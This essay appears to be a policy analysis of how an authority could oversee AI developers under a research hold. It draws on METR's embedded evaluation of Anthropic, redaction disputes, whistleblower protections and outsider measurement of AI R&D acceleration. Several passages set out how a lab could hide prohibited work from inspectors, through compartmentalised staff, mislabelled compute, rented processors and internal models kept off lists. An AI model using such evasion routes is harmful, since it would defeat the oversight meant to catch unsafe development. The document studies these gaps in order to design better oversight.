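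The veto didn't prevent a critical review in this case. But the public sees only the reviews that a company has chosen not to veto, so we can't tell from tough published reviews how often the veto matters. A reviewer who knows about the veto may also write more cautiously from the start, and comparing drafts wouldn't reveal that.

### Six desks at Anthropic

By the time that review appeared, Anthropic had changed its terms. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised to give outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access an employee has. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun to receive it. The company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It said it would instead show that material to outsiders and let them publish their conclusions.

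The fullest account of the arrangement comes from a Japanese news site. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to tools and systems as its risk assessment team. It also encouraged its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. The six are under an enforceable contract, and the rest of METR has no access to their work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but few people outside the company can question the six about how they read the evidence.

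Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. In the lowest tier, Anthropic decides what information a narrow study needs and must approve the results before publication. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions in certain categories. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier, which has much wider access and publication rights similar to the middle tier's.

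Even there, Anthropic withholds some information, including customer data, legally privileged communications and the architecture of its models, meaning how they are built internally. The company says it withholds the architecture because evaluators also work with other companies and might leak it by accident, and because it seldom matters for assessing risk. When architectural details do matter, Anthropic says it will share them with explicit internal approval.

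The exclusion would matter more to an authority trying to catch a team that quietly pushes capabilities. A better architecture is one of the main ways to make a model more capable without buying more processors. If A could keep its architecture work from inspectors, that work would be an obvious place to hide prohibited research.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The daily work is similar, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Gyges objects that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has over it. METR can't stop a training run or reject a model the way a Soviet representative could reject a gun, so its influence depends on what it can publish and how much Anthropic minds.

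While assembling material for METR, Anthropic has already found a set of transcripts (records of its models' work) that its own scan had missed. Such a gap can worry an authority even if nobody hid the transcripts. An inspector who receives a bundle of documents can't tell what the team failed to find, so an inspector who can search the original records is in a much stronger position. The discovery also resembles Olken's finding in the Javanese villages, where the prospect of an audit seemed to change behaviour before the auditor arrived. A company that expects an outsider to search its records has a good reason to check them properly first.

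### What the inspector may repeat

Under the new terms, Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, and it has the final say on whether something belongs in one of them. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that, in return, METR may describe the redactions in public and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they covered.

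METR published two documents from this closer examination on 5 November. One, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but said the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. A company that still had a veto might have been tempted to block that second finding.

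The other document, on how much AI is speeding up research at the company, was a harder test of the redaction rules. METR says at the start of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR included a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

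Anthropic's reason is plausible, since evidence that a method speeds up research will often reveal something about the method. But METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to put it together. Outsiders therefore can't check the part of the work where a second opinion would help most. METR saw hard information, but the public has to take much of it on trust. Readers have better reason to trust METR than to trust the laboratory, but they are still relying on a small group of people who can't show their reasons.

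A central authority could avoid most of this loss by having its inspectors give it private, unredacted reports. A would lose its best argument for redaction, because the authority isn't a competitor. But A would have a new one if the authority relied on B's researchers to interpret the evidence, as a short-staffed authority well might. The authority would need its own experts who work for neither team, and it should decide for itself which of A's secrets they may see.

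## Will insiders raise the alarm in a secret project?

Customers, rivals and journalists raise many of the alarms about ordinary companies. If an authority runs its AI teams in secret, these outsiders can't see the work, so only the staff can raise the alarm.

The political scientist Amy Zegart, in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, explains how secrecy makes it harder for congressional committees to learn about the intelligence agencies they supervise. A senator from Iowa has good reason to learn about farming, because organised farm interests supply free information and reward politicians who use it. Members who oversee intelligence have no similar constituency to inform or reward them. The companies that build spy satellites can't lobby openly for them, watchdog groups have little information to work with, and reporters struggle to find anything out. Members have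 to study classified papers in a secure room, and one staff member told Zegart that fewer than half of them did.

In 2005 the House Intelligence Committee held 23 hearings, while the Foreign Affairs Committee held 104. Hearings are a crude measure of oversight because, as Anderson (2011) points out in *"Eyes on Spies," by Amy B. Zegart*, bad overseers can hold plenty of them. McCubbins and Schwartz might also have attributed the low number to a lack of complaints, but in intelligence, there may be few complaints only because the people who knew of problems weren't allowed to report them.

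Overseers may not want to hear the alarm either. A legislator gets no public credit for asking a good question in a secret session, but may share the blame if a programme goes wrong after they were briefed on it. Anderson concludes that a member of Congress is often better off not knowing.

### Forty people, three of whom understand

Secret projects usually divide their staff into compartments, so each person sees only what their job requires. At A, one engineer might know that 2,000 processors had moved to the coding-tools project, and another might know that the project had received data on how scientists design experiments. Neither fact is suspicious alone, but together they suggest that A is breaking its hold.

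Suppose 40 people work on a hidden project, and each person who understands what it is has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. If all 40 understand, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. If only three understand, the chance is 14%. Each of the three would need to be about 50% likely to report the project to bring the chance back to 87%. They will probably be less willing than most to report it, because A's leader will have chosen them for their loyalty.

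The authority can partly solve this problem by asking staff for facts instead of accusations. The engineer who moved the processors can say where they went without suspecting anything. But somebody at the authority has to collect these facts from different compartments and know enough about AI research to see how they fit together.

### The CIA's secret prisons

The CIA began interrogating terrorism suspects in secret prisons in 2002. For four years it told only the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee about its harshest methods. The other members got their first briefing in September 2006, hours before President Bush acknowledged the programme in public.

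The Senate Intelligence Committee published a summary of its *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* in December 2014. Its staff had reviewed more than six million pages of CIA records. The committee concluded that the agency had repeatedly given inaccurate information to Congress, the White House and the Justice Department. It examined the 20 successes the CIA had cited most often as evidence that its interrogation methods worked, and found each account wrong in some fundamental respect. The CIA had also told overseers that it had held fewer than 100 people, but its records showed at least 119.

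In its June 2013 reply, the CIA accepted that it had been unprepared to run prisons and had made mistakes. It maintained that the interrogations had produced valuable intelligence, and denied that it had systematically and intentionally misled anyone about the programme's effectiveness. The committee's staff had worked from documents without interviewing the officers involved, so the study is better evidence of what the CIA told its overseers than of why it did so. Whatever the CIA's motives, the senators had no other source to check its account against.

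CIA staff did object, and their concerns reached someone with the power to investigate. In August 2002, officers at the first prison told headquarters that the interrogation had disturbed them, and a senior manager urged them not to speculate about its legality in written messages. In January 2003 the agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog who also reports to Congress, began a review, partly because employees feared that the CIA was violating human rights. He finished it in May 2004, but most of the committee waited another two years for a briefing on the methods.

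### Who reveals corporate fraud, and at what cost

The data on companies is much better. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17%, more than auditors (10%) or the stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%). Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

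Rewards seem to encourage insiders to speak up. American law lets someone who knows of fraud against the government sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, usually between 15% and 30%. These suits are especially useful in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare but only 14% in other industries. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found no sign that the rewards had produced more frivolous suits. Healthcare also differs from those industries in other ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap.

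If a reward tripled each person's 5% chance of reporting, the chance of exposure by the three people who understood A's hidden project would rise from 14% to 39%. But a broken hold leaves no money for the authority to recover and share with whoever reported it, so the authority would have to decide how much to pay for a true report.

The same three economists later asked how much fraud goes unexposed. When Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, collapsed in 2002, its other clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to examine the old accounts closely. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023) compares the frauds exposed at those companies with the frauds exposed elsewhere, and estimates that only about one fraud in three normally comes to light. The true share may be lower, because the estimate assumes that the extra scrutiny found every fraud.

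If a third of frauds are exposed and employees expose 17% of those, then employees expose about 6% of all frauds. This estimate is very rough because it combines two different samples, and employees might have exposed more frauds if others hadn't exposed them first. But these companies had published accounts, outside auditors and investors who could profit by finding a fraud. People in a secret AI project would have none of these to back up their suspicions, and might face prosecution for telling the wrong person.

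### What the law protects

AI researchers who raise concerns have less legal protection than most people who report fraud, mainly because much of what worries them is legal. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, which put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the company backed down after press coverage, and that the law would have given him little help.

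California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act now give whistleblowers some protection. The strongest American proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which went to a Senate committee that May. Two senators proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Neither had become law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August.

| | California (SB 53) | European Union | Federal bill |
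|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Anonymous reporting channel since November 2025, protection for reports about the AI Act since August 2026 | Not yet law in August 2026 |
| Whom does it protect? | Employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks | Anyone with a work connection to the company | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What may they report? | A breach of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | A breach of the AI Act | A breach of federal law, or a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" |
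| Does it cover a worry about pace alone? | Only if the pace creates such a danger | Only if the company neglects a duty, such as assessing its risks | Perhaps, if the worry is specific enough |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The law also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so an employee may report that a company has broken its own rules. That could cover some hidden work, if the rules are precise enough that a company can violate them.

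The federal bill would cover more. If the hold is legally binding, an engineer at A who reports that work under the hold has continued is reporting a breach. An engineer at B, which isn't under a hold, may think that B's models are improving faster than anyone can test them. B has broken no law, but the engineer might still be protected if they could name a particular danger and show that B had failed to respond to it. A general complaint that B is moving too fast probably wouldn't be enough.

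An employee who wins a case under the bill would get their job back, double the lost pay, and damages. But an employee who can't prove retaliation gets nothing, so the double pay makes up for the lost pay on average only if the employee has at least an even chance of winning. The employee may have to wait 180 days for a decision from the Labor Department before going to court. In a fast-moving project, the work they complained about could be finished by then.

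The bill has two further gaps in a secret project. It protects only a "lawful act" of disclosure, and giving classified information to someone without clearance isn't lawful. Its definition of an employer also seems to cover only private businesses, so people who work directly for a government project might have to rely on other laws, which Hastings-Woodhouse found unclear. Government contractors who report a substantial and specific danger already have protection, but the dangers of AI are often so uncertain that an employee may struggle to show that one is specific.

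Some people raise worries about pace without any of this protection. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating each other than about safety. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees agreed with him. American lawmakers responded by calling for new rules, according to *'AI could kill all humans'* (Reuters, 2026). Coxon's warning was mostly a judgement about where the industry was heading, so he could publish it without revealing a secret. An insider who wanted to prove that one team was hiding a particular model would have to reveal much more.

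### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

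OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three safety researchers, including clear violations of its rules on handling information (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. It later said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

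The three describe their dismissals differently. Korbak says OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it once she no longer needed it. Balesni, who worked with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored, believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In a joint letter on 8 October, they denied having leaked concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press. They also feared that the company would use the dismissals to justify ending METR's work or restricting its access.

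METR's access was already in dispute. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 9 September, citing a *New York Times* report that the company had dictated the terms of the audit and provided data on only one week of the incident. If that report is accurate, talking to OpenAI's researchers would have been one of METR's few ways to learn about the rest of the incident.

Outsiders can't tell whether Korbak's account or OpenAI's is right, and both could be partly true, because someone whose job is to brief an auditor can still break a rule about how to do it. But OpenAI's remaining staff know that METR's main technical contact lost his job, and OpenAI has not said publicly what he did wrong. A cautious employee would tell METR less than the rules allow. If the dismissals halved each person's 5% chance of reporting in the earlier example, the three people who understood A's project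 would expose it only about 7% of the time.

Under SB 53 and the federal bill, employees can safely report to certain government bodies or to managers with the power to act. Neither bill lists private evaluators, even those the company invited in. An authority that relies on outside evaluators should therefore add them to the list by name and state in writing what staff may tell them.

### False alarms, selfish alarms and leaks

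An alarm from inside a team may be wrong, especially when the person raising it has seen only a fragment of the work. Suppose the authority thinks there is a 5% chance that A is hiding forbidden work, and that in an honest team somebody complains by mistake 5% of the time. If all 40 people in a hidden project would understand it, a complaint raises the authority's suspicion to 48%. If only three would, a complaint raises it to just 13%, and silence lowers it only to about 4.5%. Compartments therefore make true alarms rarer and any alarm less convincing.

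A 13% suspicion justifies an inspection, which delays an honest team by a few days, but not a hold. The authority can therefore tolerate a fair number of false alarms if it responds to them first with an inspection. It will need to be more cautious if an alarm stops the work at once. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that an insider could use a claimed safety concern to sabotage a project.

Complaints can be selfish as well as mistaken. A researcher might accuse a manager who refused them a promotion, or report a rival group to get its processors. Lupia and McCubbins proposed a penalty for lying in outside complaints, and it should work here too, provided that the authority penalises only deliberate lies. If it penalised honest mistakes in the same way, the people it most needs to hear from, those who know only a fragment of what is happening, would keep it to themselves.

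The danger of leaks is a harder objection to answer. A researcher who proves to the public that A has built a forbidden model may also help a foreign laboratory build one. A government could reasonably use the law to prosecute a researcher who published the training method, but not one who told an inspector that the model existed.

### Who should receive the complaint

One way to limit leaks is to name people who are cleared to see all the secrets and promise that nobody will suffer for talking to them. American intelligence staff have had such a route since 1998. They can take an urgent concern to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees.

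In August 2019, the intelligence agencies' inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine urgent and credible. The acting director of national intelligence, whom Trump had appointed, withheld it from the congressional intelligence committees on the Justice Department's advice. The committees received it only in late September, after the inspector general had told them it existed. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April.

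An AI authority should therefore let complaints about a team reach it without going through that team's leader, and should make its inspector general hard to dismiss. Otherwise the inspector general could end up like Woodruff at Livermore, who had an accurate warning and no way to send it. A company's staff can also have trouble raising concerns with its board. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner said he had received an official warning for sending the board a memo on security.

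Even a prompt process may be too slow. Through the intelligence route, a complaint can take up to 21 days to reach Congress, and a hidden project that lasted a month would be mostly over by then. The authority could shorten the delay by sending an inspector on the day a complaint arrives and judging afterwards whether the complaint is credible.

People cleared to receive secret information can also be too few, or too bound by secrecy themselves, to do much with what they learn. In 2004 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, objected on the Senate floor to a wasteful and dangerous secret programme that he couldn't name. According to Zegart, his committee had twice voted to end it, but another committee had twice kept it going. *When Should State Secrets Stay Secret? (2015)* argues that stronger oversight has tended to increase secrecy.

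None of these routes suits a researcher who thinks the team is moving too fast. A dissent channel, which lets staff challenge a decision without alleging misconduct, would suit them better. Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes channels that only report a disagreement from those that have to resolve it, and recommends the second kind for a government AI project. If a researcher at B writes a memo arguing that the next training run should wait for better tests, the first kind would leave the leadership with little obligation to act on it, while the second would require an answer to the argument.

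Her model is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where staff can formally dispute a technical decision. A panel of three, ideally experts from outside the person's chain of command, reviews the case, and the person can appeal. A similar panel for AI could reject a bad argument about pace on its merits, and nobody would first have to decide whether the argument described a breach of the law. The panel would need a deadline, because otherwise B could finish the training run during the review.

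Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests letting a surrogate present the case so that the dissenter can stay anonymous, because fear of retaliation has often kept people from using such channels. This works well for a view that many people could hold but badly for a fact that only three people know, since A's leader could guess the source a third of the time. The authority could hide its sources better by having inspectors interview all 40 people in private every month, whether or not anybody had complained. A's leader would then have much less chance of working out who had said what.

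## Can an outsider measure how fast a team is moving?

If nobody inside a team will talk, the authority can still try to measure the team's pace from its results, its staffing and the computing power it uses. In the fullest attempt so far, in the autumn of 2026, METR tried to find out how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic had invited METR in and mostly cooperated, so the assessment is a fair guide to the best an outsider can do at present.

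### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, headcount, AI use and training compute (the amount of processing used to make a model). One of them received a job offer from Anthropic during this period and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

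METR also saw benchmark scores for models that Anthropic hadn't released. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that METR could date each model by the day most employees got access to it, and so place it on the same timeline as the public models. But the scores came from Anthropic, and METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

### What the index measures

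METR's main figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one score. A single benchmark is a poor guide to several years of progress, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. The index instead gives each model an ability *A* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and finds the values that best fit all the results together. Exam boards use similar methods to compare candidates who sat different papers. In the usual formula, the share of tasks a model solves is

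1 / (1 + *e*^(*D* − *A*)).

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty solves half the tasks. One more unit of ability raises that to 73%, but the same improvement takes a model at 95% only to 98%. METR notes that Anthropic's models now solve nearly everything on many of its benchmarks, so small differences in score have to represent large differences in ability. The size of those differences depends on how task difficulty is assumed to be distributed. If it follows a bell curve instead of the formula above, the step from 95% to 98% represents only about 70% as much progress as the step from 50% to 73%.

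Under METR's main assumptions, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

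Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. Across that range, a year at Anthropic now brings between about 16 months and three years of progress at the old rate. The judgement covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade, and it is based partly on evidence the public can't see.

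### Why the pace changed

Outsiders had wondered whether Anthropic had started training much bigger models. *Over eight months of progress in two* considers this as an explanation for the jump in ability that came with Anthropic's Mythos model. It includes a guess, based on the company's overall supply of processors, that Mythos took about 10²⁷ operations to train, but there were no reliable estimates to check this against. METR had the company's records and confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration.

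METR was much less sure of the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On that estimate, if the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the index also began to rise almost twice as fast, but in April 2024, roughly when companies began training models to reason at length before answering. nostalgebraist attributes that acceleration to OpenAI's models and finds nothing similar in Anthropic's until late 2025. Each company's pace roughly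 doubled once, so Anthropic may just have got the same benefit from the same kind of training a year or more after OpenAI did.

This is a reasonable explanation of how the acceleration began. It is a weaker one of why the pace was still high a year later, which is what METR's 80% refers to, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for that figure. An authority enforcing a hold on automated AI research would need to know which explanation was right, because under nostalgebraist's, A could double its pace without breaking the hold.

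### Twelve times faster at one's desk

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that their most capable internal model sped up their own work by about 12 times on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and individual speedup is different from the company's pace.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what an earlier, smaller claim of this kind would mean. If AI makes staff four times as productive, the company should be just as happy to give up AI and have every employee do four hours' work in each hour, including in meetings. Redwood Research thought the claim was very unlikely to be true of the models at the time.

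Even a true 12-fold speed-up of researchers would not make the company's models improve 12 times as fast. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.) Suppose that larger training runs supplied 40% of the old rate of progress and better methods supplied 60%. If training runs keep growing as before, methods must supply 160% of the old rate to double the total, so they must improve about 2.7 times as fast.

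Finding better methods requires both researchers and experiments, and experiments require processors. If researchers and experiments matter equally, and the supply of processors for experiments grows no faster than before, progress on methods rises with the square root of the researchers' speed. Improving methods 2.7 times as fast therefore requires researchers to work about 7 times as fast. Each new method is also harder to find than the last, so Cotra roughly estimates that today they would need to work 10 times as fast. The 12-fold poll result and the twofold pace can therefore both be right, and an authority that used the poll to measure the company's pace would overestimate it by a factor of six.

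Staff may also be wrong about their own speed. In METR's trials in early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). When METR (2026) updated this work in February, it thought developers were probably faster by then but had only very weak evidence of how much faster. It had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part. It also couldn't reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once.

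### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The figure of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. By Cotra's account, the company reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The technology news site SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic was less confident than before that it was still under the threshold.

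METR also read a private version of the report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company thought it more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

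The public wording accurately described the central estimate. But a reader who knows only that the figure is below two can't tell 1.2 from 1.97, which over a year is the difference between about 14 and nearly 24 months of progress at the old rate. The two versions don't show why Anthropic chose its wording. A company that wasn't trying to mislead anyone could easily have written the same sentence, since the threshold in Anthropic's own policy is two.

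The trouble is partly that the measurement is too imprecise for that question. Suppose the estimate is 1.97 with a standard error of 0.3, which is rather more precise than METR's result. The chance that the true figure is above two is then 46%. An authority that set a threshold like this for A should decide in advance what probability of exceeding it will trigger it, and require A to report the estimate and its range, not only whether the estimate was above the threshold.

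In its review of the August report, METR found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In a filing for its stock market listing in early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks METR's findings imply that the company had already met it.

Readers can't settle this themselves, because much of the evidence is missing. Anthropic redacted METR's key intermediate measures, its estimates of progress on algorithms, and the details of forecasts and bottlenecks. The public can read that METR had seen no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but can't read the analysis behind that conclusion. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, defended the redactions as protecting commercially sensitive details but acknowledged that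 they made METR's work harder to check. The February report also relied substantially on non-public evidence, including Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

### Processors and power

A team that secretly pushes ahead needs processors, so an authority would probably start with records of how its processors were used. METR used such records from Anthropic to rule out one explanation that outsiders could only guess about. But an authority that watched only these records could miss a lot. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in a year when its training compute did not grow unusually fast, so an overseer waiting for a surge in training would have had no reason to worry.

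The total also doesn't show what the processors were used for. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes sharing three measures with the public: compute allocation, the share of research that AI performs, and how well people oversee AI agents. Compute allocation would be useful from a company that labels its work honestly, but A chooses its own labels, so it could mislabel the compute used for a hidden project.

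An inspector can check some of the labels a team gives its computing jobs by repeating part of the work. Suppose a team reserves a thousand processors for a week of safety tests but spends a third of that time training its next model. If the inspector reruns one test in a hundred from the saved inputs and finds that the full set would take less than five days, the team has to explain the other two days. The team could defeat this check by making the tests look slower than necessary, but its own engineers might question the slowdown.

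Power use is harder for a team to falsify, because the electricity company has its own meter. Suppose A declares 20,000 processors at a site, and each needs 1.5 kilowatts including its cooling. The site should draw about 30 megawatts when all of them are busy. A reading of 36 megawatts would suggest that A has about 4,000 undeclared processors. Checking the meter would catch a secret extension to the building, but it would miss processors that A rents elsewhere. A declared processor also uses much the same power whether or not its work is permitted. Power readings are therefore mostly useful for checking that the compute logs cover all the machines at the site.

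### People and code

One researcher at Anthropic told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor behind the speed-up. The authority can easily check headcount against the payroll, and transfers between projects can reveal more than the total. If A's five best specialists in automated research all moved to coding tools in the month after the hold, the authority should look at the work on coding tools.

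This signal gets weaker as AI does more of the work. If AI makes each researcher ten times as fast, four people can do what forty did, at least where progress is limited by staff rather than computing power. Four people are easier to hide on a payroll, and they are also less likely to expose the project. If each person who understands it has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that anyone does falls from 87% with forty people to 19% with four.

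The authority could instead count what people produce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI tools spread, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates from this figure that AI coding tools alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, under standard economic models and if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Some of his colleagues disagree. Even if he is right, a surge in code would show only that A's people had better tools, which permitted work would also produce. The same surge in a project that A describes as dormant would be much more suspicious.

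### Internal models and tests

A list of internal models with their scores would help an authority more than any of these records. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the record of Anthropic's public models could be explained by a single jump, with Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace. Including the newer internal models rules out that explanation and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

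METR dated internal models by when most employees could use them. That works well at a company that gives its staff its best model, but it would miss a model that A reserved for a dozen people. A can also leave that model off any list it writes itself.

The authority can run its own tests on whatever models A hands over. This at least stops A from choosing the questions or rerunning a test until it likes the result. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, it had ten business days of access and used five tasks. In one, a version of a public contest called the NanoGPT Speedrun, the model has to speed up the training of a small language model on a limited budget. METR used the results to help judge whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model.

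A test can show that a model is able to do research, but not how long the team has been using the model or what else the team has built with it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that even public models' research abilities are becoming harder to measure. To keep its tests useful, an authority needs a steady supply of new and difficult tasks that the teams haven't seen, but the people best able to write them probably work for the teams.

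### How a fixed compute limit loses its grip

An authority could instead forbid any training run above a certain size without its permission. Such a limit is simple to state and fairly easy to check, but it weakens over time because better methods let a team reach the same ability with less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Up-to-date figures for a leading company would be better, but METR's estimates of Anthropic's algorithmic progress are among the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

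Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ operations and, as the outsider guesses, training a model with the abilities of Mythos takes 10²⁷. The compute needed has to fall tenfold, or halve 3.3 times, before A can train such a model without asking. If each halving takes eight months, this will happen after about 27 months.

If AI is now making methods improve 2.7 times as fast, as in the version of Cotra's calculation above, the halving time falls from eight months to three, and the same run fits under the limit after 10 months.

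| Time for the required compute to halve | Months until the run fits under the limit | What the limit must fall to after a year to stay as strict |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 47 | 55% of its starting level |
| 8 months | 27 | 35% |
| 5 months | 17 | 19% |
| 3 months | 10 | 6% |

These figures assume that better methods help small training runs as much as large ones. Some methods may help mainly at large scale, in which case the limit would last longer. But A may also have methods the authority doesn't know about. If those methods already halve the compute A needs, the run fits under the limit one halving sooner. At the fastest rate in the table, that means after about 7 months instead of 10.

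The authority can keep lowering the limit, but doing so will catch more and more harmless work. Suppose ten runs a year exceed the limit now, and the number doubles each time the limit halves. If the limit had to halve every eight months, the authority would have about 28 runs to examine after a year. If it had to halve every three months, there would be 160. The authority would then need a much larger staff to enforce a limit that once caught only a few exceptional projects, or an additional way of deciding which runs to examine.

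### Finding one hidden project

METR measured the overall pace of a company that wanted the measurement to succeed. The work took only two and a half people eleven weeks, or a little over half a year of one person's time. At that rate, an authority could assess both A and B every quarter with about five staff.

Finding an undeclared project at A would be harder, and a better estimate of A's overall pace would hardly help. Suppose the project takes 5% of A's people and processors. Permitted work might slow by about 5%, which is too little to notice when the uncertainty range is 1.5 to 2.8. The project's results wouldn't appear in the scores, because A wouldn't report them. METR also depended on Anthropic's researchers to explain the internal numbers, but A's researchers could give an innocent explanation for every number.

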